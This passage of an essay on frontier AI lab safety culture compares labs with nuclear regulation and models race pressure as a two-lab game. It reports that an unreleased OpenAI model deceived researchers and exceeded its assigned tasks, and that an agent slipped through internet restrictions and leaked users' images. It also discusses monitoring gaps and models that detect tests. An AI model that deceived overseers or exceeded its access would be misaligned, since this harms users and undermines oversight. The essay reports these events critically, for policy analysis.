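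On 28 September, while that pause was still in effect, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, but in testing it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

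This is the best example of a lab acting as INSAG wanted. OpenAI had a product, a planned release month and strong competitors, and it gave up the release because of what its own tests found. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, in mid-November. The short delay doesn't show that the standard was lax, since a reactor can also restart quickly once workers have fixed the fault. But the Preparedness Framework has no numerical limit for deceptive or unauthorised behaviour, so outsiders have no fixed standard for comparing the two models.

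On the day it announced the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new capabilities emerge unpredictably. By November it had introduced safety cases, and it required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

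*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

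Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a lab stopping in advance. Its weakened policy did not plainly require the delay, so the decision depended on the judgement of the people now in charge. INSAG wanted managers who would make such decisions, but also arrangements that would still work under worse managers.

### Critics, grades and a lawsuit

Some insiders have doubted that these companies put safety first. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, an example of INSAG's concern about adequate resources. The complaint predates the current framework and the 2026 stops, so it is better evidence of how safety can lose priority than of how OpenAI works now.

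The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, since it has called for limits on AI development. The grades also came before the pauses, but a two-week pause does not provide the long-term plans that the companies were marked down for lacking.

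California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". In its August account, the company said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. That is a reasonable way to allocate monitoring if OpenAI judged the risks correctly.

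## Can a lab under race pressure put safety first, and should it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time for safety in 2026, so a lab can put safety first for at least a few weeks. Whether it can keep doing so depends partly on its rivals. Race pressure is the pull to move faster because someone else may get there first, and under it a lab gives up more by being cautious when its rivals aren't.

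### A race between two labs

As an illustration, suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Without seeing the other's choice, each decides whether to be careful or to rush. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80 percent chance. The winner then has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident if it rushed and a 1 percent chance if it was careful. An accident reduces each lab's payoff by L, regardless of which lab caused it.

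When only one lab rushes, the chance of an accident is

80% × 10% + 20% × 1% = 8.2%.

A lab can therefore expect these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 − 0.01L | 20 − 0.082L |
| Lab rushes | 80 − 0.082L | 50 − 0.10L |

A lab does better by being careful against a careful rival when 0.072L is more than 30, so L must exceed about 417. If the rival rushes, the condition becomes 0.018L > 30, which raises the threshold for L to about 1,667.

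If L is below 417, each lab does better by rushing, whatever it expects the other to do. With L at 200, both labs rush and can expect 30 each, although they could have expected 48 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking the promise.

When L is between 417 and 1,667, each lab does best by doing what the other does. If L is 600, a lab should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 59 percent chance that its rival will be. In that range, an agreement to be careful can work if each lab can check that the other is keeping it, since neither gains by breaking it while the other is careful. When L is above 1,667, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

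When L is low, the labs need a penalty as well as an agreement. A fine of more than 30 for rushing would make care the better choice even if the labs lost nothing from accidents. But inspectors have to be able to recognise rushing, and if they catch only half the cases, the fine must exceed 60.

Liability after an accident has to be much larger, because accidents are rare. Suppose courts make only the lab at fault pay damages, and labs lose nothing else from an accident. Damages must then exceed 400 to make care more profitable than rushing when the rival is careful, and 625 when the rival rushes. The 625 is far below 1,667 because a careful lab that loses the race no longer suffers a loss from the winner's accident. But even 400 is four times the prize, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

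*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a more general race, in which several teams of varying skill each choose how much safety to give up for speed. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that giving up a little safety could put it ahead. This suggests that labs should be more careful about publishing how capable their models are than about publishing how they protect them. It doesn't weaken the case for inspections in the two-lab game, because there the labs learn about each other's safety choices, not their capabilities.

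### Investors and habits

Both thresholds in the game rise in proportion to the prize. Doubling the prize to 200 raises them to about 833 and 3,333, so two labs that would have kept an agreement at an L of 600 now both rush. Investors can raise the prize for a real lab by rewarding it for the size of the market it hopes to win.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. In September, Karpf had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf added in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned,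 but not concerned enough to delay the listing.

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining by six weeks. The shares had fallen below the offer price within a week of the listing, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they stood about 45 percent above it. Investors did not obviously punish the company, though many things move a share price and the delay was short. A delay long enough for a rival to take many of Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test.

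Money is only part of the difficulty. In the 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim listed reasons why AI companies would struggle to develop a safety culture even if they wanted one. People in the field disagreed about what the risks were. Safety cultures in other industries usually rely on routines such as checklists and drills, but most AI risks were rare, lay in the future or affected outsiders, so there was little to practise. AI companies had also inherited a norm of openness from academia and a habit of moving fast from start-ups. At nuclear operators, by contrast, Manheim thought everyone understood that a safety problem stops everything. The Davis-Besse case suggests that this was not always true.

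The events of 2026 have changed the second obstacle most. Labs now have real incidents to study and have practised stopping and restarting work. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones is another routine staff can rehearse.

Agreement about the risks has grown but remains limited. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. But President Trump has called the idea that AI is dangerous a "hoax". Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether labs need months or many years to deal with it.

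Start-up habits have probably changed least.

### The case for running labs like nuclear plants

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He attributed the year's incidents to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

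Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he complained that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he said no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted labs to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He also argued that the AI industry had not even defined alignment, the training of AI to respect human values. Because models are getting better at detecting tests, good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

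Giving safety priority isn't enough, since a company can sincerely put safety first and still make a careless mistake. In one incident before OpenAI's September pause, an AI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). A second barrier might have stopped the agent. But barriers take time to build and test, so a lab that always puts its launch date first won't have enough of them.

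OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That is close to a threshold rule, if OpenAI can tell how much capability it can safely manage.

The most common objection to Robinson's position is that a careful lab may lose the lead to a careless one. The two-lab game partly supports this objection. If one of two rushing labs becomes careful, its chance of winning drops from 50 to 20 percent, while the chance of an accident falls only from 10 to 8.2 percent. If both labs are careful, the chance of an accident falls to 1 percent.

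Amodei argues that a careful company near the front can raise the others' standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a reputation for care would have to be worth up to 30 to cancel the advantage of rushing. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still "woefully inadequate".

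A threshold rule requires a lab to stop only while it is outside its limits, and governments can apply the same limits to its rivals. A lab that fears losing the lead has good reason to want common rules, but much less reason to ignore its own limits before those rules exist.

However, common rules need something to measure. The NRC has a numerical benchmark for reactor accidents, but nobody can confidently calculate a comparable figure for a new AI model.

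The leak rule at Davis-Besse did not depend on a probability estimate, and staff could check for leaks by looking. Labs could adopt similar limits, such as a ban on unmonitored agents or on training runs with live internet access. These limits would be most useful against known failures. Engineers understood why a leak was dangerous, but nobody knows which visible conditions would guarantee that a very capable model is not deceiving its developers.

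The nuclear comparison also has a weakness that better measurement would not fix. Nuclear operators don't compete for a single prize. A plant that closes for a month loses a month's revenue and can then sell electricity again, so we can learn little from the industry's record about what companies do when they fear losing everything.

It is uncertain how well this describes AI. OpenAI still launched a new flagship model in November after its September pause. If a lab that rushed against a careful rival won only 60 percent of the time, the thresholds in the game would fall from 417 and 1,667 to about 185 and 278. The race could still become winner-take-all if AI models begin to build their own successors, because a small lead might then grow too quickly for anyone to catch up. Labs would then feel the most pressure to rush at a time when an accident could do the most harm.

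Delay also harms people outside the lab. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors could cure his disease, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still wants to slow down, because a disaster could also destroy these benefits.

As a rough calculation, suppose a one-month delay postpones all the benefits of AI by a month but cuts the chance of losing them forever by 1 percentage point. If the benefits are steady, the delay is worthwhile as long as they would otherwise last more than 100 months, or a little over eight years. A ten-year delay with the same effect on risk would be worthwhile only if the benefits lasted more than a thousand years. Short delays that reduce the risk are therefore easy to defend, even though some people will die waiting, but long delays need to achieve far more.

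### Who would set the limits?

Critics also suspect that established companies want shared limits to protect themselves. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit their own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford inspectors and paperwork more easily than a start-up.

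Several details of the plan count against the charge of capture. Amodei wants the government to be able to block companies, including his own, from releasing frontier models, training them or using them internally. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied with the rules could still be held liable. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. This would restrict the leading lab most, because it has the best model to help with its research. The charge of capture would be stronger if the final law made small companies with weaker models meet the same requirements.

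In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should start regulating themselves without waiting for a law, though he still considers government regulation essential. He describes the firms as "hostages of one another" and cites the nuclear industry as an example of successful self-regulation. The comparison with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, is attractive because a serious AI accident, like a nuclear one, could turn the public against every company in the industry. A nuclear consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the NRC's.

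But INPO had a regulator behind it that could close plants, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. After a White House meeting in the autumn of 2026, AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts rather than government rules. Karpf objects that independent monitors work in banking because the government can impose serious penalties.

AI labs also have more to hide from each other than power companies did, since a visiting expert from a rival might learn how to build a better model. Even in nuclear power, several start-ups are avoiding requests to join INPO, which is voluntary, according to E&E News reporting cited by Futurism. An AI equivalent would have the same problem if a reckless newcomer could stay out.

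OpenAI's proposal for common standards is more ambitious, but vague. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the company doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

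OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. 凤凰网 notes that outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal describes no method of enforcement. In the two-lab game, it could help labs that already want to be careful and need reassurance about each other, but it would not restrain a lab that gains by cheating.

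A private agreement might also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to hold back models could look much like that. The labs have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Labs can avoid much of the problem by sharing safety methods, as INPO's members do, without agreeing on release dates. If a government sets the limits, the labs don't need an agreement with each other.

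Liability is easier to keep, because it already exists. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but thinks regulation is needed as well. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. The game supports this view, because damages would have to exceed four times the prize for liability to be enough. A lab also has no financial reason to worry about accidents larger than one it expects would bankrupt it.

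Regulators can fine labs for breaking safety rules before an accident happens, but the current fines look small. If the prize in the game were worth just one year's turnover, the European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would need to be ten times as high. The power to block a model, which Amodei's plan includes, would be a stronger deterrent because it takes away what a lab hopes to gain by rushing.

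### What one lab's delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a model of AI progress to estimate how long several of these measures would delay particular milestones. It reports the median of a wide range of results. Using this method, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

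Repeated waits cause longer delays. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

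Lifland considers even this far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would also rather cap the computing power labs use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Such a cap would avoid some of the measurement problem, because computing power is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

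These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but a one-off delay by a single lab would have to be many times more effective than Lifland calculates to give the rest of the world much time. Anthropic, however, waited mainly to improve security and alignment, which a lab can do alone. If that work prevents the theft or escape of a model, the delay is worthwhile even if no rival slows down.
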